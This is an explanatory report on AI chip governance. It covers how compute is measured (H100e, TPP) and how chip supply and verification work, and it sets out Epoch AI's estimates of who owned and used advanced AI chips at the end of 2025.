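# Hardware verifiability for AI training: who holds advanced chips and how access to them is monitored

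## AI chips, and what it means to know who holds them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of training and running artificial intelligence models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Training a frontier model, one among the most capable of its time, takes thousands of these chips working together for months. The chips are large, expensive and hard to copy, and only a handful of companies make them, so governments and researchers ask who has them as a way to find out who could train such a model. This method can miss developers because a company can train a model on chips it has never owned, and a list of chips can omit a whole warehouse even if every entry is correct.

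### From a chip to a data centre

According to Nvidia's 2023 datasheet, the most powerful version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and draws up to 700 watts. Manufacturers mount four or eight of these chips in a server, where direct links let them exchange data at 900 gigabytes a second. A separate network, which can use Nvidia's InfiniBand equipment, joins the servers into a cluster. A data centre is the facility that houses the cluster and provides its power and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes clusters from data centres because one data centre can house several clusters, so finding the building does not reveal how many are inside.

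Training a large language model takes many chips, partly because a single chip has too little memory but mainly because it would take too long. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes, more than four H100s can hold, and training needs several times that for its working data. Developers split a training run across many chips that exchange results at every step, so the links between chips matter nearly as much as the chips themselves.

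*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimates the power draw of one such cluster, a 20,000-H100 machine announced by Amazon's cloud division. At 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, the machine would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. According to Baker and colleagues, frontier development was already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025. An ordinary office building could not run that many.

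### Counting compute

"Compute" can mean work done, for example over a whole training run, or capacity. Work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Capacity is measured in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that an international agreement could set its limit in either unit. A limit in FLOP applies to a run, which someone has to observe or reconstruct, while a limit in FLOP/s applies to a cluster before it has run anything.

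A chip's FLOP/s depends on how many bits it uses for each number, since shorter numbers are quicker to multiply. It also depends on whether the maker assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second for the H100 with sparsity, and says in a footnote that the figure is half that without it. Comparisons therefore usually use about 1,979 trillion. At 16 bits, the figure halves again to about 990 trillion.

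Two units build on that number. The first is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses in *AI Chip Owners*, its set of public estimates. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit rate, without sparsity, by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For chips with no 8-bit mode, it uses the 16-bit rate. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two clusters with the same H100e may differ a good deal in how well they train a large model.

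Total processing performance, or TPP, is a legal unit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, defined it in the Federal Register, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number, in trillions per second, of steps that multiply two numbers and add a third. Makers count each such step as two operations, hence the 2, and the first two terms together normally equal the figure on the datasheet. BIS takes the rate without sparsity, and where a chip works at several bit lengths it takes the highest result. For the H100 that gives 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The 16-bit rate gives the same answer, because half the speed at twice the length cancels out. In the October 2023 text, BIS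 set its main threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. It also controlled chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they packed enough of it into each square millimetre of silicon.

What connects capacity to work is a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves in practice. It is always below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 per cent utilisation, a single H100 would need about 8,000 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would need about 146 days, or about 73 if the developer could do all the work at 8 bits with the same utilisation.

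Someone who knows the chips, the duration and the utilisation can also use the formula to work out the total. This is in essence the hardware-based method of measuring training compute in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which also describes a parameter-based method that starts from the size of the model. A count of chips alone fixes only two of the terms. It limits how much computing the holder could have done in a given time, but does not show whether the holder trained one large model, ran a chatbot or left half the racks idle.

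### Owner, holder and user

Up to three parties can be said to have the same AI chips. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips rented from a cloud company. The cloud company bought the chips but has no space of its own left, so it keeps them in a data-centre operator's building. The cloud company is the owner because it has title to the chips, the operator is the holder because they are on its premises, and the developer is the user because its work runs on them. A sales record would identify the cloud company, and a site visit would identify the operator. Neither would identify the developer, whose name is in the cloud company's customer files.

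This sort of arrangement is common. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent most of the chips they use, and Epoch AI attributes that capacity to the cloud companies rather than to the developers. Microsoft rents some of its capacity from "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, and then rents it out to its own customers. Ownership can also be unclear, as when outside investors hold part of a data centre through a joint venture.

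The distinction matters for controlling chips as well as for counting them. Sastry and colleagues argue that whoever possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting the network or the power. This is true when one company both owns and houses the chips. In the example above, however, the operator can cut the power while the cloud company decides who can run work on the chips, so a government that wanted to stop a training run would have to know which company to contact.

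### From verifiable claims to compute governance

The idea of using hardware as evidence about AI development predates the current AI boom. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked how an AI developer could give outsiders reason to believe its claims about its own conduct. They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can support or undermine, though not necessarily with certainty. Most of their proposals concerned institutions and software, such as outside audits and logs of how a system was made, but a chapter on hardware included how computing resources are distributed across actors and how people access and monitor them.

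That chapter already contains several tools that later proposals rely on. One is remote attestation, in which a device uses a secret key to sign a statement about itself that a distant party can check. Another is the know-your-customer check, in which a cloud provider finds out who is renting its machines. Brundage and colleagues also wanted at least one AI laboratory to measure in great detail the computing power behind a single project. They cared about who had the chips partly for the sake of fairness between researchers, because an academic without computing power could not test industry's claims about its models.

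Four years later Sastry and colleagues, again including Brundage, shifted the focus from developers who want to prove claims about their work to governments that want to monitor, steer or stop AI development. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but chips, they argued, differ in four ways: large clusters are detectable because of their size and power use; chips are excludable, since one party can keep another from using them; they are quantifiable; and their supply chain is very concentrated. They used these properties to derive a range of possible policies, including compulsory reporting by cloud providers and an international chip registry. They disagreed about which of these would be desirable, and gave a whole chapter to the dangers, including threats to privacy and the concentration of power.

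The 2024 paper overstated how easily computing power can be verified when it described it as something that can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring and reporting are easy enough, as the units above show, but a year later Baker and colleagues found that many of the technologies needed for verification did not yet exist or had never faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

### Correct and complete

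Monitoring, verification and access control are different activities, though people use the first two terms interchangeably. Monitoring is collecting information about chips, for instance by requiring companies to report their purchases. Verification is testing whether a particular claim about chips is true. Access control is deciding who may have or use them, as governments do with export licences. A government can do any one of these without the others. It can refuse a licence without being able to check where the chips went, or collect declarations for years without testing any of them.

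Baker and colleagues describe what verification would have to establish if states agreed on rules for large-scale AI, by which they mean thousands of chips working for several months. Organisations would declare the clusters they own and what they use them for. A verifier would then check that the declarations describe each item correctly and are complete, with no undeclared clusters or undeclared uses of declared ones.

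Correctness and completeness call for different evidence. If a company declares 20,000 chips at one site, an inspector can count them and read the serial numbers on a random sample. That is good evidence that the declaration is correct, but even the most thorough inspection of that site would not show whether the company has another 5,000 chips somewhere else. Baker and colleagues add that a party set on cheating will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. They admit that this argument ignores practical costs, since the least watched route may also be the most expensive. It is still a good reason to worry more about whether declarations are complete than about whether they are accurate.

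One way to test completeness is to have a total from somewhere else and see whether the declarations add up to it.

### Why anyone can count the chips at all

The supply chain could provide such a total, because every advanced AI chip from the leading designers passes through a few factories. Lithography prints the circuit pattern on silicon. The finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, all made by ASML of the Netherlands. TSMC of Taiwan uses those machines to make the logic chip, which does the arithmetic. The logic chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside it in stacks and feeds it data. A packaging step then joins logic and memory into one unit.

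Koopmanschap and Barten report that, as of July 2026, ASML was still the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and TSMC made almost all advanced logic chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produced high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominated advanced packaging, and no alternative came close in scale or yield. Little had changed since Sastry and colleagues described the supply chain in 2024, when they also put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics chip design at over 90 per cent.

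Because there are so few factories, an inspector at the packaging stage could in principle count every chip that leaves. The number unaccounted for would be that total minus the chips that owners have declared, those still in stock, and those that have broken or been scrapped. Koopmanschap and Barten think this tracking would be enough, for now, to keep newly made chips from disappearing unnoticed. They argue that a secret factory is not a realistic worry at present because a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly.

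Their argument covers only new chips. Millions were already in use before anyone proposed counting them at the factory, and a verifier would have to trace those through old sales records or search for them. Huawei also designs its own accelerators, the Ascend line, and a count at TSMC would miss any made in Chinese factories. Sastry and colleagues mention the view that a manufacturer could produce high-end chips without extreme ultraviolet light, though considerably less efficiently, so ASML's monopoly does not entirely rule out Chinese production.

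A factory's count also doesn't show who ends up owning the chips. Chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, and according to Epoch AI, that customer is sometimes a firm that assembles servers and resells them.

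## Who owns AI chips: Epoch AI's estimate from company accounts

No public list shows who owns the world's AI chips, but chip designers report their revenue every quarter, and their largest customers report what they spend on buildings and equipment. Epoch AI combines these accounts with press reports and analysts' estimates. Its *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips of each kind the designers have sold, and *AI Chip Owners* then divides those chips among the buyers. The method needs no inspectors or cooperation from the companies, but nearly every figure is an inference.

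### From revenue to chips

Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI estimates how many were sold by dividing revenue by price. In its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia earned $115.3 billion from data-centre products. Of this, $102.3 billion came from "compute", which excludes networking equipment. Epoch AI subtracts up to 5 per cent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models based on what Nvidia's executives told investors, and divides each model's revenue by an average price.

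The revenue figures are reliable, but the prices are much less so because Epoch AI pieces them together from press reports and analysts. For the H100 and its successor, the H200, it assumes an average price of $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. Revenue of $10 billion would therefore mean 400,000 chips at the lower price and about 310,000 at the higher one.

Nvidia has given outsiders one good check on these counts. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. For the same period, Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are close, but the model is about 15 per cent short on Blackwell. Because each Blackwell chip counts for roughly 2.5 H100e, the model's estimate of total computing power is around 7 per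 cent below Huang's figures. The match on Hopper is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI (2026) adjusted the model to fit Nvidia's number. When the group fixed a coding error in January 2026, the corrected count was above that number, and it raised its price assumptions to bring the count back down.

Google's TPUs have no sale price, because until the end of 2025 Google kept them all to use itself or rent out. It buys them from Broadcom, which does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI hardware in its 2025 financial year. Around 65 per cent of that, or $13 billion, came from custom processors, and Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion of it to Google. To estimate what Broadcom charges for each TPU, Epoch AI adds up the likely cost of the silicon, memory and packaging and assumes a margin of around 60 per cent. A TPU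 that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. The estimate for the newest model, the TPUv7, is about $12,000.

Epoch AI takes its volume estimates for Huawei directly from analysts, whose figures for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). Epoch AI uses about 800,000 because SemiAnalysis gives far more detail and the department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

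Epoch AI estimates that the designers had sold about 20 million H100e in total by the end of 2025, more than half of it in that year. The total omits the processors that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, those of smaller firms such as Cerebras, and consumer graphics cards. Epoch AI thinks the missing AI chips make up less than 10 per cent of the world's stock, though it admits its research on most of these companies was shallow.

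### Dividing the chips among buyers

Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold up to the end of 2025 to Google, every Trainium chip (Amazon's own design) to Amazon, and every Huawei chip to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and often sells to them through firms that assemble servers.

Nvidia's largest customers are the hyperscalers, the biggest data-centre companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and usually Oracle. For most of 2025 Nvidia told investors that "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean the hyperscalers except Meta, which had no cloud business. The disclosed share is partly an estimate, because Nvidia estimates its indirect sales from purchase orders, product specifications and internal data, according to its annual report.

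To split the total between companies, the group turns to analysts. For Meta, Bloomberg's analysts gave 10 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue in August 2024 and 9.3 per cent in January 2025. Omdia, another research firm, estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 against Microsoft's 485,000, which works out at about 8.4 per cent of revenue. Epoch AI settles on 9.5 per cent. About 88 per cent of Nvidia's revenue came from data-centre products, and Meta presumably bought no gaming cards, so Meta's share of data-centre revenue was

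9.5% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 11%.

The 11 per cent figure is for 2024, and Nvidia's sales grew enormously in 2025. To see whether Meta kept pace, the group compared Meta's implied spending on Nvidia products with its capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment), which reached $72 billion in 2025. If Meta's share had stayed at 11 per cent, the proportion of its capital expenditure going to Nvidia would have fallen that year, which would be odd for a company that was spending more mainly because of AI. With a share of 13 or 14 per cent, that proportion rises slightly, so the group raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

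There is little evidence for the change. The group also used Meta's capital spending to estimate how much could have gone to Nvidia, and again got about 11 per cent. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 12.5 per cent of estimated sales, but never confirmed that it had. The group's choice of 13 per cent is reasonable, though 11 per cent would also have been defensible.

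An error of two percentage points would amount to about 60,000 Blackwell chips at $37,000 each, based on Nvidia's compute revenue of $111 billion for the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year. Those chips would count as about 150,000 H100e, more than seven times the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster described in the previous section. An error of that size is acceptable when estimating Meta's place in the market, but too large when trying to account for every large cluster.

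Nvidia's disclosures limit Epoch AI's adjustments, because the customers' shares have to add up to what the company told investors. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said its top five customers made up "a little over 50%" of data-centre revenue, so Epoch AI scaled down its estimates of all five shares until they totalled 53 per cent.

One more step turns a share of revenue into a share of chips, since large buyers pay less. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then for each dollar they receive

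(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average price would suggest. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 per cent, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06, so 13 per cent of the revenue becomes roughly 13.5 per cent of the chips. Meta is also probably the largest buyer of AMD's AI chips. Its total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), was about 2.3 million H100e.

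Two buyers, CoreWeave and xAI, disclose enough about their facilities for Epoch AI to estimate their chip holdings from them. CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds, grew from 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 to 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. That is an increase of 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip including the rest of the server. By the end of 2025 its capacity had reached 850 megawatts. Epoch AI converts this growth into chips, allowing for the higher power draw of newer models, and adds an estimate of chips awaiting installation, which gives a total of about 852,000 H100e. At typical rents, the installed chips would have earned CoreWeave $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with its actual revenue of $5.1 billion. For xAI, the developer that now belongs to SpaceX, Epoch AI uses the operating capacity of its two data centres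 in Memphis and estimates about 550,000 H100e.

CoreWeave's figure is more convincing than Meta's because estimates from power capacity and from revenue give the same number. The figure also depends on CoreWeave selling little except computing and telling its investors a great deal about it.

### The ranges and what they cover

Nearly all the inputs described so far are uncertain, so Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as the price of an H100 or Microsoft's share of Nvidia's revenue, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The headline figure is the median of the results, and the range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. In the sales data, most ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median.

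The estimated ranges for two companies can overlap even when it is clear which of them owns more chips. If Nvidia sold more chips than the median estimate, Microsoft and Meta both own more than their median estimates, and Microsoft still owns more than Meta. The overlap comes mostly from uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, which shifts both companies' estimates in the same direction.

Epoch AI's ranges reflect only the uncertainties included in its model. Before Amazon published a figure, the group had inferred from the company's data centres that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. In February 2026 Amazon said it had just over 1.4 million, and the following month Epoch AI cut its estimate, which had been about 1.8 times too high. In January the group had also changed its assumptions about which generations of TPU were being produced when. This raised the estimated number of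 TPUs by only about 5 per cent, but their estimated computing power by 36 per cent. Because Google is the largest owner in the dataset, these assumptions, which the group based largely on asking experts, significantly affect the world total.

### Who owned the chips at the end of 2025

The ownership figures run to the end of 2025. The table lists them in H100e, along with the total and the remainder that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026.

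| Owner | H100e, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle | about 14.3 million | 71% |
| of which Google | about 5 million | about 25% |
| of which Meta | about 2.3 million | about 11% |
| Chinese companies, official purchases | 1.12 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 0.85 million | about 4% |
| xAI | about 0.55 million | about 3% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | about 17% |
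| Total | 20.2 million | 100% |

Google leads because of its own chips, called TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates their capacity at almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other four hyperscalers had acquired most of their computing power from Nvidia.

Epoch AI's later estimate is that the five hyperscalers control 71 per cent of the world's compute, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. In an earlier release, it put their share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60 per cent. The estimate most likely changed because of an error that Epoch AI (2026) reported on 15 April 2026. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the total by around 1 million H100e. Epoch AI does not link this error to the change in share, but the arithmetic fits, because the hyperscalers' 14.3 million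 H100e is 71 per cent of the corrected total of 20.2 million and about 68 per cent of the inflated total of 21.2 million.

Chinese companies together owned less than any one of the four largest hyperscalers, and Epoch AI found that the Chinese share had been falling. Huawei supplied roughly 710,000 H100e of the Chinese total. Most of the rest came from Nvidia, largely in models it had weakened to comply with US export rules. These figures exclude smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

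Koopmanschap and Barten write that 15.7 million of 20.2 million "chips" can be traced to the company that owns them, but the unit must be H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone shipped about 1.25 million chips in 2024 and 2025, more than the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten give for all of China. In H100e, Huawei's 710,000 and Nvidia's 400,000 add up to 1.11 million, which is close to their figure. The 15.7 million is likewise the sum of the H100e figures for the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI.

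### The chips without a named owner

About a sixth of the total falls under "Other". Epoch AI has no full breakdown, but thinks the most important group is the dozens of smaller neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Some of the chips belong to "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the United States promote to serve national interests. These projects made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies own most of them, so they overlap with the neoclouds. "Other" also includes research bodies, such as the US national laboratories, and businesses that buy chips for their own use. Tesla is included too, although it has disclosed that it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

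Most smuggled chips are probably in this category too. Epoch AI assumes that they passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies rather than through the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI. Nvidia counts such a chip as an ordinary sale, so it is already in the world total, under a legitimate customer's name or no name. Since 30 April 2026, Epoch AI has estimated smuggled chips separately, in a category that users of the data can switch on.

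Koopmanschap and Barten reason that researchers could probably trace much of the 4.5 million H100e outside the named companies, including China's. This would leave on the order of a million H100e unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

That bound is too optimistic. Nobody has yet done the tracing, and the Oracle mistake alone changed the remainder by as much as the bound itself. The chips that Epoch AI leaves out could add another 2 million H100e if they make up close to 10 per cent of the world's stock. "Other" is also calculated by subtracting the named owners' chips from the total, so any error in their shares changes it. If Meta's share is 11 per cent rather than 13, "Other" grows by two points even though nobody has hidden any chips.

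The same problem limits the method as a test of whether declarations are complete. Comparing declarations with a total works best when the two come from different sources, but most of the named shares here are fractions of Nvidia's own revenue, and Epoch AI makes them add up to the total. Only the figures for CoreWeave and xAI, which together hold about 7 per cent of the stock, come from the buyers' side.

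### Sold, installed and in use

A chip that has been sold may not be running yet, because after Nvidia records the sale, someone may still have to build the server, ship it and install it. Epoch AI estimates that if this takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to 12 million. CoreWeave reported that the time between delivery and first income was about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

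The ownership figures exclude unsold stock. At the end of 2025 Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion, about 30 per cent of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have worn out or gone out of service, because it considers most chips in the total too new for this to matter much.

Epoch AI assigns chips informally to whichever company seems to control them, even when ownership is shared, and warns against using its figures to value a company's assets. Outside investors own part of xAI's second Memphis data centre, but Epoch AI counts all of its chips as xAI's. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle is reportedly buying all the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own or co-own the site, and OpenAI is the customer. Epoch AI assigns all of those chips to Oracle.

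The dataset also does not show who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates this separately. Some developers are also becoming owners. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUv7s in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt of computing for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips, or about 1.4 million H100e. The rule that Google owns every TPU will therefore no longer hold for 2026.

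These estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which launched the sales data in January 2026, put the total at "more than 15 million" H100e. Epoch AI later estimated that the stock tripled during 2025 and might double or triple again in 2026. At that rate, the chips in the table would be less than half of the stock by the end of 2026.

### Countries, companies and governments

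The ownership data don't cover where the chips are, and American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the best available split by country, based on public information about roughly 500 machines. Each machine used AI chips and, when it started work, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the leading machine at the time. By March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance in the dataset and China 15 per cent.

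Companies' share of the performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20 per cent. In 2019 the leading machine was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and hardware worth an estimated $7 billion.

Pilz and colleagues estimate their dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. They relied on company announcements, existing lists and web searches, so unpublicised machines are likely to be missing. They believe the overall distribution is still broadly representative. One reason to doubt this is that Google says very little about where it has installed its TPUs, which make up nearly a fifth of the world's stock by Epoch AI's later estimate.

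China's 15 per cent is nearly three times its share in the ownership data. Part of the gap may come from the dates, since American companies bought heavily during the rest of 2025. The two datasets also measure different things, as a machine in China need not belong to a Chinese company, although most chips that Chinese companies own are probably in the country. Uneven coverage could explain much of the rest, because at least four-fifths of the capacity is missing and adding a few unreported American clusters would lower China's share considerably. The American lead is too large for such errors to reverse, but the exact percentages are not reliable.

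## Who uses AI chips: the compute of five leading developers

OpenAI rents its chips from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and in 2025 Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google. Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes the company's policy as "partnering rather than owning" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. A list of chip owners would therefore leave out both companies. It would also overstate how many chips Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have, because each laboratory gets only part of its parent company's supply. Meta uses many of its other chips to recommend posts and advertisements, and Google rents out many of its chips to cloud customers, including Anthropic.

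Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how the group estimates what five developers have available for research, training and inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A chip counts as used if the developer can run work on it, even if it sometimes sits idle. The group published these estimates for December 2025 in September 2026:

| Developer | H100e, median | 90% range | Main evidence |
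|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | An assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | An assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Two known data centres |

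It is unclear which developer had the most compute, because DeepMind's range contains all of OpenAI's. Meta's laboratory probably did not have the most, but it may have had more than Anthropic. The ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, but Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI had more, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50 per cent more money in 2025. SpaceXAI probably had the least of the five.

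All five developers are American. Epoch AI (2026) attributes this selection largely to its familiarity with the US industry. Its data don't cover the leading Chinese developers or any chips they rent abroad.

### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.7 million H100e

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. Friar gave 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. To convert these figures into chip counts, Epoch AI needs to know which chip models OpenAI was renting. It assumes that the chips added each year matched what Nvidia had been selling about a quarter earlier, because OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips and tends to keep them for years.

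A simplified version of the calculation uses two kinds of chip:

- A Hopper chip and its share of the server draw 1,275 watts. Epoch AI adds about 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which makes 1,453 watts for 1 H100e.
- A Blackwell chip draws 2,090 watts on the same basis and counts as 2.53 H100e.
- At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.48 Hoppers for each Blackwell. That combination draws 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts and provides 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e.

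This works out at about 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts corresponds to about 1.8 million H100e, or about 1.1 million physical chips. The full model gives 1.74 million H100e. Its power figure is slightly higher, at 1,950 megawatts, but it also includes some older A100 chips, which do much less work per watt.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment. Epoch AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it does. If it also covers cooling and other losses, the equipment's power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7, and at 1.7 OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks the figure excludes these losses partly because the industry usually quotes power that way and partly because 1 million seems surprisingly low. The second reason is weak because it relies on an expectation about the number being estimated.

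OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing is better evidence. It was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The total for 2025 understates the rate in December, because OpenAI kept adding chips. If spending grew steadily, it had reached about $24 billion a year by then. Epoch AI's spending model gives a median of 1.64 million H100e, which implies a price of roughly $1.70 for an hour of one H100e:

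$24.4 billion ÷ (1.64 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.70.

That is plausible, as SemiAnalysis found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025 and some of OpenAI's contracts were older and probably more expensive. The two medians are within 6 per cent of each other, but the spending model's range is 1.14 to 2.41 million, which is wide enough to include most reasonable estimates. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. The check makes the lowest interpretation of the power figure unlikely, but it can't detect an error of 20 or 30 per cent.

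### A rival's memo and two parent companies

OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, though OpenAI had an interest in looking bigger than its rival. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia chips and TPUs, which provide about 977. At the average of 865 H100e per megawatt, 1,377 megawatts provides about 1.19 million H100e.

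Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42 per cent of OpenAI's, although the memo put its power at nearly three-quarters of OpenAI's. The gap may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Data on the data centres support the memo's figure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held 470,000 H100e, and an Amazon site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably used held about 200,000. Those two sites would make up more than half of the estimate before counting anything Anthropic rented elsewhere.

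For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned and assumes that 69 per cent, or 3.42 million, were running. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI counts some of that half as DeepMind's, because the cloud business runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies. It guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half, which is 46 per cent of the running compute, or 1.58 million H100e.

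These guesses are why DeepMind's range is so wide. SemiAnalysis estimated that training and research at DeepMind took about 40 per cent of Google's compute. This is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's figure, because adding the compute used to serve Gemini's consumers would leave almost nothing for Google's other internal work. It is also unclear whether Google measured its half in power, money or operations per second.

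The estimate for Meta's laboratory is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that it uses 52 per cent of Meta's running chips, plus about 90,000 H100e of rented capacity. The evidence for the split includes industry analysts' remarks on a podcast, and Epoch AI calls its range "vibe-sy". The estimate for SpaceXAI is much firmer, because most of the company's chips are in two Memphis data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and it has published many of the chip counts.

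### Less than half of the running chips

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that these five developers together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute. The claim depends on the lag between sale and operation: about 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if it was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. The September medians give these shares:

| Developers | One-quarter lag | Two-quarter lag |
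|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 15% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI | 22% | 30% |
| All five | 38% | about 47% |

A longer lag also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. If 55 per cent of Google's chips and 62 per cent of Meta's were in operation, the low ends of Epoch AI's assumptions, the five developers had about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 per cent of 12 million. Using the five medians, which total 6.13 million H100e, would overstate the share at 51 per cent.

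Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that Epoch AI does not count as OpenAI's. Including these chips might raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%, which would bring the five developers' combined share to just over half if chips take two quarters to install. Josh You's conclusion is therefore a close call under that assumption, but fairly safe if installation takes one quarter.

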